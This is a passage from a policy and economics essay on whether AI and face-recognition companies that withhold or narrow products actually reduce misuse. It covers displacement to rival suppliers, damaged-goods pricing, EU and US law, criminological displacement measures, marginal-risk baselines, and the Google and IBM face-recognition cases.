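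A company may also say that its own share of the harm is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where each of the 100 residents has a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice what any single bandit took, but together the bandits leave the village without lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, also rejects the excuse that an imperceptible contribution is harmless. But the story doesn't settle the case of complete displacement, where other suppliers would replace everything a company stopped selling and the total harm would stay the same.

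A company that believes its own restraint is useless still has a reason to support rules that also bind its competitors. In BSR's *Google's Human Rights by Design*, Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee (2019) wrote that industry standards, public policy and regulation might be necessary because Google was one of several sellers. Such rules could limit what rivals and makers of add-ons sell, but they would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

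## The case against leaving the choice to companies

In 2018 Google was withholding face recognition from sale until it had worked through certain questions, and the company itself would decide when it had done so. Gizmodo's *Google Claims It Won't Sell Face Recognition Tech* pointed out that it was unclear how Google would make that judgment. Some critics of narrow products care more about who decides than about whether misuse moves to other suppliers. They object to a private seller making the decision at all, when neither its customers nor the people in the photographs have any say in it.

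These critics disagree about what goes wrong when companies make this choice. Civil-liberties groups mostly think voluntary limits are too weak, because a company can reinterpret or drop them. Others think the limits give a company too much power over who gets the strongest tools and what they pay.

### Limits that a company can drop

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed Google's decision. In a statement the same day, Nicole Ozer of its California branch called it "a strong first step" (ACLU, 2018). But she did not treat it as settled, and SC Media reported in *Google commits to not selling general-purpose facial recognition product* that she promised to "continue to put Google's feet to the fire".

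A month later, in a letter that Human Rights Watch (2019) published, the ACLU and more than 80 other organisations asked Google to commit to never releasing a face recognition product that governments could use. The groups feared that people would stay away from protests or places of worship if the state could identify everyone there. They wrote that the dangers of face recognition "can only be fully addressed by stopping its use by governments". No company can achieve that by withholding its own product, since the police can use another company's. The groups therefore partly agreed with the sceptics who expect displacement, but they concluded that Google should withhold its product anyway and that governments should stop using the technology.

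The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, came to distrust corporate promises. In January 2024, S.T.O.P. (2024) accused Amazon of breaking its police moratorium, after the Justice Department disclosed an FBI project that used Rekognition. Whether Amazon broke the moratorium depends partly on whether the FBI is a "police department". The company that writes a voluntary limit also interprets it, whereas a court would interpret a statute. Albert Fox Cahn, the group's executive director, said, "We shouldn't have to trust companies to keep us safe". S.T.O.P. wants Amazon to stop supplying the police permanently, and it wants a law against police use of face recognition from any supplier.

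Some activists also suspect companies of supporting weak rules to prevent strong ones. Their main example is a 2020 law in Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters. According to Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*, the bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the law "the definition of progress". The law requires sellers of face recognition services to allow independent tests for accuracy and bias. Except in emergencies, government agencies generally need a warrant or another court order to identify people in real time or track them persistently.

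The ACLU of Washington had supported two other bills, which would have halted the technology while the communities it affects decided whether the government should use it at all. It argued that the rules technology companies favoured would "threaten to legitimize" face surveillance, and that the first draft of the law, which Microsoft strongly supported, undermined existing protections under the state constitution. The final version did not satisfy it either, and in its response to the law's enactment, the ACLU of Washington (2020) promised to keep pushing for a moratorium.

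The episode is weaker evidence than it first appears. Washington's association of sheriffs and police chiefs also opposed the bill, for roughly the opposite reason, which suggests the police expected the law to constrain them. Nobody knows whether legislators would have passed a moratorium if Microsoft had stayed out of the debate. But Microsoft helped choose the rules for a product it sold, and those rules gave individuals no right to sue.

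Even people and groups that agree on taking the decision away from companies want different laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and ACLU California Action want to ban all government use of face recognition. Tsukayama (2024), in *Weak “Guardrails” on Police Face Recognition Use Make Things Worse*, dismissed half-measures as not "up to the task". In February 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) endorsed a narrower ban, which would stop immigration officers from acquiring or using the technology. Representative Ted Lieu's bill, *H.R. 4695* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would let the police keep the technology under supervision, and has sections on logging and auditing searches, testing for bias and giving notice.

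In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports asks sellers to use technical means to confirm that speakers have agreed to have their voices cloned, and asks governments to enforce existing consumer law more strongly. These measures would leave the general capability on sale, unlike a ban on government face recognition. The difference makes sense if honest customers have good uses for cloned voices, while the government's use of face recognition is itself the danger.

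### Power over customers

A company that vets its customers can decide which banks may defend themselves with the best available model, a power that ordinary sellers rarely have. R Street made this complaint about Project Glasswing. The company might also be tempted to favour its investors and partners or to refuse customers who compete with it, and a refused applicant may never learn whether the reason was safety.

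Tighter voluntary limits would make this problem worse. People who worry that a company's promises are weak may want it to refuse more customers, but those worried about corporate power may want it to publish its criteria and accept everyone who meets them. A law could do both by banning some sales and setting open conditions for the rest.

Critics also suspect that companies restrict products partly for the publicity. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell freely also advertises how capable the product is. In Google's case, the benefit would have been a better reputation. Gizmodo acknowledged that the 2018 statement might be "virtue signaling meant to stir good publicity", and noted that Google had used the same sentence to criticise unnamed competitors.

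It is difficult to tell whether a company's warning is sincere or a sales pitch, because both can use the same words. If the company lets outsiders test the capability, they can at least find out whether the warning is true. It also helps to know how much money the company gives up by restricting the product. Neither fact reveals what its executives were thinking, but a company that exaggerates a danger and gives up no revenue deserves less trust than one that turns away paying customers over a danger others have confirmed.

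### When a worse version is more profitable

Companies had reasons to sell reduced versions of their products long before anyone worried about AI misuse. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) showed that a manufacturer may deliberately damage some of its goods to price discriminate, which means charging customers different prices based on their willingness to pay. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of two Sharp DVD players. Sharp hid a control on one of them, so it could keep the savings of making both in bulk and still sell the other as clearly better. Software companies can do this even more easily, by switching off features.

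Suppose an AI company has one model and two groups of potential customers, and that serving another customer costs nothing. The company could also sell a reduced version that lacks some advanced functions. Each customer would pay up to these amounts a month:

| Customers | Full version | Reduced version |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 businesses | $100 | $50 |
| 200 hobbyists | $30 | $25 |

If the company sells only the full version, it earns the most by charging $100. The 100 businesses buy it, bringing in $10,000, and the hobbyists get nothing. At $30, all 300 customers would buy it, but the company would earn only $9,000.

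Now the company adds the reduced version at $25. A business that values the reduced version at $50 would come out $25 ahead by buying it, so the company has to cut the price of the full version to at most $75 to offer businesses as good a deal. At these prices, the businesses buy the full version and the hobbyists buy the reduced one. The company earns $7,500 from the businesses and $5,000 from the hobbyists, or $12,500 in total. Adding the worse product earns it $2,500 more, even if removing the functions made nobody safer.

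The businesses also gain, since each pays $25 less than before. The hobbyists pay exactly what the reduced version is worth to them, so they lose nothing, and a slightly lower price would leave them better off too. This is what Deneckere and McAfee mean when they say damaging goods can produce a Pareto improvement, a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody.

With 300 hobbyists instead of 200, adding the reduced version would leave the businesses worse off. A company with only the full version would charge $30 and sell to all 400 customers, for $12,000. By adding the reduced version it could earn $15,000, but each business would pay $75 for the full version instead of $30. The company would gain $3,000 and the businesses would lose $4,500 in total. Whether customers should welcome a reduced version therefore depends on what the company would have sold without it.

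McAfee proves in *Pricing Damaged Goods* that the strategy is unprofitable when the reduced version is worth the same share of the full version's value to every customer. If that share were half in the first example, hobbyists would pay only $15 for the reduced version. The company would have to cut the full version's price to $65 to keep the businesses from switching, and would earn $9,500, less than the $10,000 it could make by selling only the full version.

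A company might sell a full and a narrow version either to prevent misuse or to make more money, but what it removes, whom it sells to and what it charges can help show which. To make more money, it removes what high-paying customers would miss most and other customers would miss least, whereas to prevent misuse it removes what criminals want, even if that drives away hobbyists who would have paid. A company that only wants to price discriminate will sell the full version to anyone with the money, while one that cares about safety turns away rich customers who fail its checks and accepts poor ones who pass. Safety justifies a higher price for the full version only to cover the extra cost of vetting and serving its customers, so the prices of paired models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are relevant evidence of motive.

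These signs alone can't settle whether a company is restricting a model for safety or for profit, because it may have both motives. It might restrict the model out of real concern and then discover that approved customers will pay extra. Another sign is how the company responds when people misuse the reduced version. If it tightens the restrictions even though doing so reduces sales, that is hard to explain as price discrimination.

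The model also doesn't explain every narrow product. A seller of damaged goods needs to sell the better version to somebody, but in 2018 Google did not offer general face recognition at any price. A desire for good publicity would explain that decision better than price discrimination.

### What companies can say in reply

Companies can answer that the law is slow and that they have to decide what to sell in the meantime. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but legislators have since postponed many of its duties for high-risk systems, including those for biometric systems such as face recognition. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027, more than three years after the Act entered into force.

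A company that sells a capability to everyone is also making a decision. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts* contrasted Google's restraint with the attitude of Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, who had suggested waiting for society's eventual "immune response" to the technology's problems. The ACLU criticised Amazon for marketing face recognition to law enforcement in the meantime. So at least some civil-liberties critics accept voluntary restraint as a stopgap but object when a company offers it in place of a law.

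Companies can also say that they have asked for laws. Microsoft supported Washington's law, and major technology firms have backed a federal bill on voice and likeness, according to S&P Global (2026). Such support is most convincing when the law would hurt the company's own business, for example by forbidding a sale it now makes, and less convincing when the law would mainly require what the company already does, since such a law can burden competitors without affecting the company. None of these replies is a reason for a company to keep the decision once legislators are willing to make it.

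### What European law already narrows

The AI Act is an example of legislators setting the limits instead of companies. Two of its bans concern face recognition, and both have applied since February 2025.

The broader ban covers AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping, which means collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras without looking for anyone in particular. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a tool that gathers faces from social media into a database of several billion images. The ban applies to sellers as well as users and makes no exception for the police. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not seem to stop the police from using databases scraped before it took effect. The ban also doesn't cover targeted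 scraping or the scraping of voice samples.

The Act also bans the police from using live face identification in public places, though companies may still sell the technology. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a country can pass a law that allows exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

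The AI Act's rule resembles a warrant requirement. Some of its exceptions resemble Amazon's, such as the one for finding missing people, but Amazon relies on its customers to keep a promise, while the Act requires an outside authority to approve a search before it begins. The ban doesn't cover face verification or later searches of recorded footage, although the postponed rules for high-risk systems will apply to the footage searches.

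Because of those omissions, some Europeans consider the law too weak. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) argued that the Act still allowed broad use of face identification in public. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, had wanted a full ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces. Its *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* warned that permitting some uses "risks legitimising" them. The ACLU of Washington made the same objection to Microsoft's preferred law, so replacing a company's rule with a legislature's does not remove the objection.

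In July 2026 the EU went further and required companies to narrow certain products before selling them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* bans AI systems made to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or audio of people without their consent. It also bans selling a general-purpose generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, classifying outputs, restricting uses and detecting abuse, which are much the same methods that companies use voluntarily. Developers may still build the underlying capability, but they may not sell it in the EU without the restrictions. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

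Even under the regulation, companies keep some influence over what the law requires. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently unlikely. The state of the art is largely what leading companies have built, so a company that develops a better filter may raise the legal standard for its competitors. The regulation also lets regulators consider how a company released its system, including as open source, when they judge what the company should do after someone bypasses the safeguards.

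The Act requires less for ordinary voice cloning. Companies have to mark synthetic audio so that others can detect it, and since 2 December 2026 this has included audio from systems that were on the market before August. The Act doesn't require sellers to check that the speaker agreed unless the system is meant for intimate material.

### What American law leaves open

In the United States, much of the law on face recognition is local. The ACLU of Maine counts more than 20 jurisdictions that have banned their own police from using it. Those bans do not bind federal agents, and immigration officers now identify people with a mobile app called Mobile Fortify. EPIC says Immigration and Customs Enforcement does not let people opt out and keeps the data for 15 years. Members of Congress were still introducing bills on the subject in late 2026. EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics* lists one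 from Senator Ed Markey on 30 September that would stop the government from using face surveillance and other biometric surveillance technology.

Congress came closer to acting on cloned voices. The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right over their voice and visual likeness. It would make people and companies liable for distributing unauthorised AI replicas, and platforms liable for hosting replicas they know the person did not agree to (S&P Global). Platforms would also have to remove deepfake images not licensed by the person portrayed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026), but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September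 (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

A narrow product's consent check stops a customer from making a clone, whereas the bill's liability for distribution would mostly apply after the clone exists. Liability suits a fake song on a streaming service, which the singer can find and have removed. It does less against a fraudster who plays a cloned voice to one victim over the phone and already expects to break the law.

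Civil-liberties groups don't all support the bill either. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) gives the EFF's view that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The EFF wants to ban government use of face recognition but opposes this voice bill, which would regulate what private people may publish.

Without a new federal law, US regulators would have to rely on existing ones. Consumer Reports found that four of the six voice-cloning companies it examined had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. It argues that selling such products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer protection law.

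## How to tell reduced misuse from moved misuse

A company that narrows a product can count the customers it refuses and the requests it blocks, but because of displacement and leakage, neither count measures how much harm the restriction prevented. Judging the restriction requires comparing the total harm that misusers do through all suppliers with the harm they would have done without it.

### A simple model

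The following formula is only an illustration. It adds leakage to the earlier calculation of when a restriction increases harm, where q was called k:

R = l + (1 − l) × s × q

R is the share of the original harm that remains after a company replaces a general capability with a narrow version. Leakage, l, is the share of the original harm that people still do through the narrow version. Of the misusers the restriction blocks, a share s switch to another supplier, where each does q times as much harm as before, and the rest give up.

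Suppose a tenth of the harm gets past the restriction, 60 percent of the blocked misusers switch to a substitute, and the substitute is so poor that each of them does half as much harm. Then the remaining harm, as a fraction of the original, is R = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.37, so the restriction prevents 63 percent of the harm. Now suppose nothing gets past the restriction, but 90 percent of the misusers switch and each does 20 percent more harm because nobody monitors the substitute. Then R = 0 + 1 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so total harm rises by 8 percent.

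The share of harm prevented is 1 − R, which equals (1 − l) × (1 − s × q). As long as leakage (l) is below 1, it changes the size of the effect but not its sign, which is positive only when s × q is below 1. With l at 0.5, the first restriction would prevent 35 percent of the harm instead of 63, and the second would increase harm by 4 percent instead of 8. Closing loopholes in a narrow version therefore prevents more harm only if the restriction already reduces harm, and adds to the harm if the restriction already increases it.

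Since s can't be more than 1, total harm can rise only if q is above 1. Researchers can rule out an increase without counting the people who switch, as long as they can show that a misuser does no more harm with the substitute than with the original product. They can test part of this by giving both products the same task. It is harder to find out how much longer a criminal can keep operating when no seller can ban or trace them.

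The share s must be weighted by harm. In the earlier example of 90 opportunists and ten professionals, R is 0.19 if people are simply counted and 0.78 if they are weighted by harm. The three quantities can also affect one another. A stricter filter may drive out skilled misusers who had been getting around the old one, and they are the most likely to switch, so l falls while s rises. R covers only misuse, so it leaves out what legitimate users lose.

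Economists have measured how much of a legal activity stopped and how much moved after access was restricted. Twenty-five US states have passed laws since 2023 that require age checks on adult websites, and some prominent sites, including Pornhub, responded by blocking everyone in those states. For *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (2026), Brown, Davis and Pope tracked individuals' browsing. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, about 30 continued through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, about 10 moved to the unrestricted sites, and about 10 stopped.

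For the sites that blocked people, l is therefore 30/50, or 0.6, and s is 10/20, or 0.5. If an hour counts the same on any site, q is 1 and R is 0.8. Visiting legal websites is not misuse, and a fraudster may behave differently. But the study could separate leakage from switching because it followed the same people across suppliers.

Less direct data are easier to misread. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* used Google search trends and found that, three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51 percent, while searches for a site that did not comply had risen by 48.1 percent. The two percentages have different starting points, so their similar size doesn't show that almost all the searches moved from one site to the other. The paper concluded that overall consumption had probably fallen.

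### How criminologists measure displacement

To test the long-standing objection that locks, cameras and patrols only move crime elsewhere, criminologists count crimes in three areas before and after a measure begins. The target area gets the measure. The buffer area, usually the surrounding streets, is where displaced crime would most likely go. The control area is similar to the target area but unaffected by the measure, so it indicates what would have happened without it.

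Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a way to combine these counts, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). If T, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the target, buffer and control areas, and 1 and 2 mean before and after, the formula in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* is:

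WDQ = (B₂/C₂ − B₁/C₁) ÷ (T₂/C₂ − T₁/C₁)

Dividing by the control area's count removes trends that affect the whole city. The numerator is then the change in the buffer area, and the denominator is the change in the target area, which is negative if the measure worked. In that case, a positive WDQ means crime also fell in the buffer area. A WDQ between 0 and −1 means displacement cancelled part of the gain, and one below −1 means displacement was larger than the gain.

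*A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler and Ratcliffe, 2018) gives figures adapted from a scheme to reduce crime in rented housing in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) is (157/318 − 178/308) ÷ (110/318 − 207/308), or about 0.26, so the buffer area benefited about a quarter as much as the target area. If crimes in the buffer area had instead risen to 250, the WDQ would have been about −0.64, and displacement would have cancelled almost two-thirds of the target area's reduction.

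If all the displaced crime goes to the buffer area and the control area stays steady, the WDQ equals −(s × q), so a researcher can tell whether a measure backfired without knowing how many offenders moved or how much harm each did afterwards.

The WDQ is unreliable when crimes are few, because its denominator may be close to zero. It also has no usable standard error, so an analyst can't easily tell a real effect from chance. Wheeler and Ratcliffe propose adding up the changes in the counts instead, with a second control area for the buffer. But their test also works poorly when crimes are few. If each area averages five crimes, a measure would have to prevent more than 12 to stand out from chance, which is almost impossible. For the same reason, no one could count the biological attacks that a restriction prevented. People have to rely on tests of how much a model helps an attacker when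 the harm is a rare catastrophe.

The best-known review of displacement covers situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder or riskier to commit instead of trying to change the people who commit them. Guerette and Bowers (2009) examined 102 evaluations containing 574 observations of whether crime had moved (displacement) or benefits had spread (diffusion). They found displacement in 26 percent of the observations and diffusion in 27 percent. They could estimate the overall effect for 13 of the evaluations, and when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

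Benefits can spread because offenders don't know exactly where a measure applies, or overestimate how risky crime has become. A fraudster banned by one AI company might likewise assume that other companies run the same checks. The formula for R has no term for this, so it would underestimate the ban's effect.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, the 26 percent figure is the share of observations that two reviewers judged "consistent with" displacement. It does not mean that a quarter of prevented crime moved elsewhere, because the reviewers did not record how much crime had moved. Some displacement may also have escaped detection. The Center warns that offenders may move to places with no data or to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

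Switching AI suppliers is most like tactical displacement, in which offenders commit the same crime by a different method. Only 49 of the observations covered this type of displacement, of which 11 showed displacement and six showed diffusion. Most of the evidence is about crime moving between places, so it is less informative about misuse moving between suppliers.

### Why software differs from a street

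Some of what criminologists know about offenders applies to AI. The Center reports that career criminals and people who want money are more likely than casual offenders to find another opportunity. By the same reasoning, police forces with cases to solve are likely to find another supplier, while fraudsters who act on impulse may give up.

Offenders prefer places they know, so crime is less likely to move to places farther from the target area. A casual shoplifter won't cross town to avoid a guard at the local supermarket. Distance doesn't deter people who misuse AI in this way, because a rival company's website is no farther away than the first company's.

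A buffer can be a service as well as a physical area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of problem behaviour moving from a subway to the buses, and researchers could likewise treat rival AI suppliers as the buffer. The researchers would have to guess which rivals misusers might choose and persuade those companies to share data.

Skills also spread more easily through software. Somebody who can no longer steal in a familiar way may have to learn a new method, and casual offenders often don't bother. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a professional team could remove an open-weight model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to run. The share of misusers who switch could therefore stay low for months and then jump when somebody releases an easy-to-use tool.

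When a site bans a model, copies can survive elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models, banned models that imitate real people. *404 Media* called this a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual AI pornography. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Preserving the models doesn't prove that the ban failed, because nobody knows how many people followed them to the new site or how many images they made there.

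### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for judging marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. The method was written for open-weight models, but it can also compare a release with a more restricted one. In the model above, the marginal risk of selling a general capability instead of a narrow version is (1 − R) times the original harm. This is 63 percent of the original harm in the first example and negative in the second.

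The method has six steps, which Kapoor and colleagues illustrate with altered sexual images of people who did not consent to them:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individuals or online groups make images of public figures or people they know.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
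3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a charity coordinates takedowns across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. People can fine-tune an open-weight model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the result, it is much easier for a beginner to use than Photoshop. There had already been several real incidents.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Stopping the spread of general image models is not feasible, because many run on a phone or a laptop, but websites can remove models made for this purpose.
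6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, misuse may continue on small or encrypted platforms even if the large ones act.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added considerable risk in this case. They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They reached that conclusion in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models such as Mythos Preview have since put both assumptions in doubt. Because the sixth step requires analysts to write down their assumptions, readers can see which part of the argument to revise.

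Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Hazell's paper on spear phishing did not cover existing defences such as spam filters, which stop many of these emails no matter who or what wrote them. An incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open-weight models increased the danger. In November 2026 the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported that most evaluations still failed to compare models systematically with existing tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) noted that most organisations don't even list possible misuses systematically, which is part of the first step in the framework Kapoor and colleagues used.

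Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits. It also covers only dangers people have already identified.

### Which baseline to use

Later critics have focused on the choice of baseline, meaning the situation an analyst compares the new model with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates, past cases and expert reviews to estimate how much harm people would do without any language model. A company could instead compare its model with models already on the market. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the right baseline is often unclear, as is whether it should include the company's own earlier models.

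The choice of baseline can greatly change the answer. Suppose ten models are released one after another, and each raises the existing risk by 5 percent. Each company can truthfully describe its addition as small, but the risk ends up 63 percent higher than at the start. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can look safe in this way while the combined danger becomes unacceptable, and asks developers to disclose which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "bad risk management policy" to judge each open-weight release against the one before.

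Percentages can also mislead when the original risks differ in size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

The choice of baseline affects what companies do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that at least six companies' safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's policy had a similar provision but required the company to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

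A company that relaxes a restriction for this reason is assuming that s × q is already about 1, so the restriction prevents almost nothing. Williams and colleagues argue that misuse would stay at the same level only if misusers knew about the competitor's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models together. They doubt the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely. They add that companies often lack the information to judge a competitor's capabilities or safeguards. A company may therefore wrongly conclude that its restriction is useless and relax it, and its competitors may then cite that decision to justify relaxing their own.

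The problem is how companies use the comparison, which still has value. Testing whether one restriction works means accounting for existing substitutes, but judging whether AI has become too dangerous requires a baseline from before those substitutes existed.

### The data that are usually missing

To estimate s, researchers would have to know what people did after a company turned them away. The company has a list of refused applicants, but it may not know which of them meant harm, and honest ones are more likely to answer a follow-up survey. Companies could compare their lists to see whether people refused by one later applied to another, but this would raise privacy problems and miss anyone who used a false name. The lists also leave out people who saw the checks and never applied.

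Data on substitutes are even harder to get. Rival companies have records of their own customers but little reason to publish evidence of misuse, and developers of downloaded models have no such records. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models and altered copies on public websites, but says these don't make up for the missing data. Download counts don't measure misuse either, because one download may be used for many frauds or none.

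Finally, researchers need a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the restriction. The age-verification laws provided one because only some states passed them. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* used a synthetic control, a mix of unaffected places weighted to match the affected place before the change. If an AI company restricts a product everywhere at once, researchers have no unaffected place to compare. The company could restrict the product in some countries first, but misusers could use VPNs to reach the unrestricted version, as many visitors to adult websites did. Until the comparison was finished, the company would also have to keep selling customers in the other countries a capability it considered dangerous.

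## Face recognition and whether other sellers filled the gap

Face recognition is the oldest test of whether rivals supply what a cautious company withholds. Google held the technology back in 2018, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits in June 2020, so other sellers have had more than six years to respond. Police and immigration agencies in the United States and Britain still have plenty of suppliers, but that doesn't prove that the restrictions led the agencies to them.

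### Google's closed gallery

Google launched Celebrity Recognition on 30 October 2019 for companies that wanted to search their films and broadcasts. Video is almost impossible to search without tags, and Barnes and Schwartz wrote that tagging was expensive and laborious. Approved customers could submit a picture or video, and the software compared the faces in it with a gallery that Google maintained. When it found a match in a picture, it returned the celebrity's name and marked where the face appeared.

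The gallery covered thousands of actors and athletes from around the world, using images Google had licensed. Customers couldn't add anyone, even for private use, because Google wanted to keep them from turning the product into a general face recognition tool. According to Google Cloud's developer guide, *Celebrity recognition*, a customer sent an ordinary face detection request and added a setting that specified the built-in gallery. With a different gallery, the software could presumably have identified other people.

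Google's staff also reviewed applicants for the tool by hand to check that they were established media or entertainment companies, or partners with an approved use. Customers could submit only professionally produced material, such as films, television programmes and sports broadcasts. Celebrities could ask Google to stop the tool from recognising them, and anyone who suspected misuse could report it through a form.

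Many of these limits followed advice from BSR, the consultancy that assessed the product before its launch. BSR had found no agreed definition of "celebrity", and a loose one could have allowed children into the gallery. It recommended including only people who had deliberately sought a role in public life. Google limited the gallery to people whose main profession involves voluntarily attracting media attention. BSR also recommended the opt-out, the screening of customers and the limit on footage. It argued that mainstream films present little danger, but that news reports, users' own videos and closed-circuit television are more likely to show vulnerable people.

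The software kept strangers out of the gallery, and the manual review kept out customers from other industries. The limit on which videos an approved customer could submit was much weaker, because it existed only in the terms of service. BSR warned that Google had "limited insight" into how customers used the tool and would find it hard to tell whether they were following the terms. It suggested training customers and talking with them regularly about how they were using the tool, which would help more with careless customers than with dishonest ones.

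The closed gallery made this weakness less dangerous, because a customer who broke the terms by submitting security-camera footage could at most have identified the celebrities in it. The remaining risks fell mostly on those celebrities. BSR feared that once governments knew media companies had such a tool, they would ask for data on where particular people had been, or demand the removal of scenes with politically active stars.

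Google Cloud deprecated the version for still images on 16 September 2024 and set its shutdown for 16 September 2025, almost six years after the launch. Google Cloud gave no reason in its deprecation notice. Media companies had at least one alternative, since Amazon was also advertising celebrity recognition in early 2024, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*.

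Google's product provides no evidence about whether police switched to other suppliers. Google had not been selling a general face search, so it had no police customers who could switch. A tool that recognises only film stars and athletes also would not help police identify an unknown suspect. The other three companies had already put more general products on the market.

### IBM and the meaning of "general purpose"

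On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress. According to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020), he told them that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He added that IBM opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

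Later that year IBM agreed to help the British police search for faces and other biometric data. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* describes an IBM interface that would let officers search police databases using another company's matching algorithm, which the Police National Database already had.

IBM then won a much larger contract on 28 June 2023, for an initial five years, according to the award notice from Britain's interior ministry (Home Office, 2023). IBM was to run a platform that matches fingerprints and faces for the police, the immigration service and the passport office. The notice divides the project into five stages. The third brings face matching to immigration records, and the last is "facial matching for law enforcement". The notice put the contract's value at £65.7 million, which the Home Office later corrected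 to £54.7 million.

In *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, Wilding described the contract as a return to a market IBM had said it was abandoning. IBM denied that the contract conflicted with its letter. A spokesman said the platform would help officers identify suspects from a database of photographs and fingerprints but could not accept video, which a system for picking faces out of a crowd would normally need.

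The contract is compatible with the letter's wording. Krishna had ruled out general-purpose *IBM* software, which leaves room for a custom platform that runs someone else's software. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* pointed out that IBM never defined "general purpose". Nobody outside the company could therefore say exactly what it had given up.

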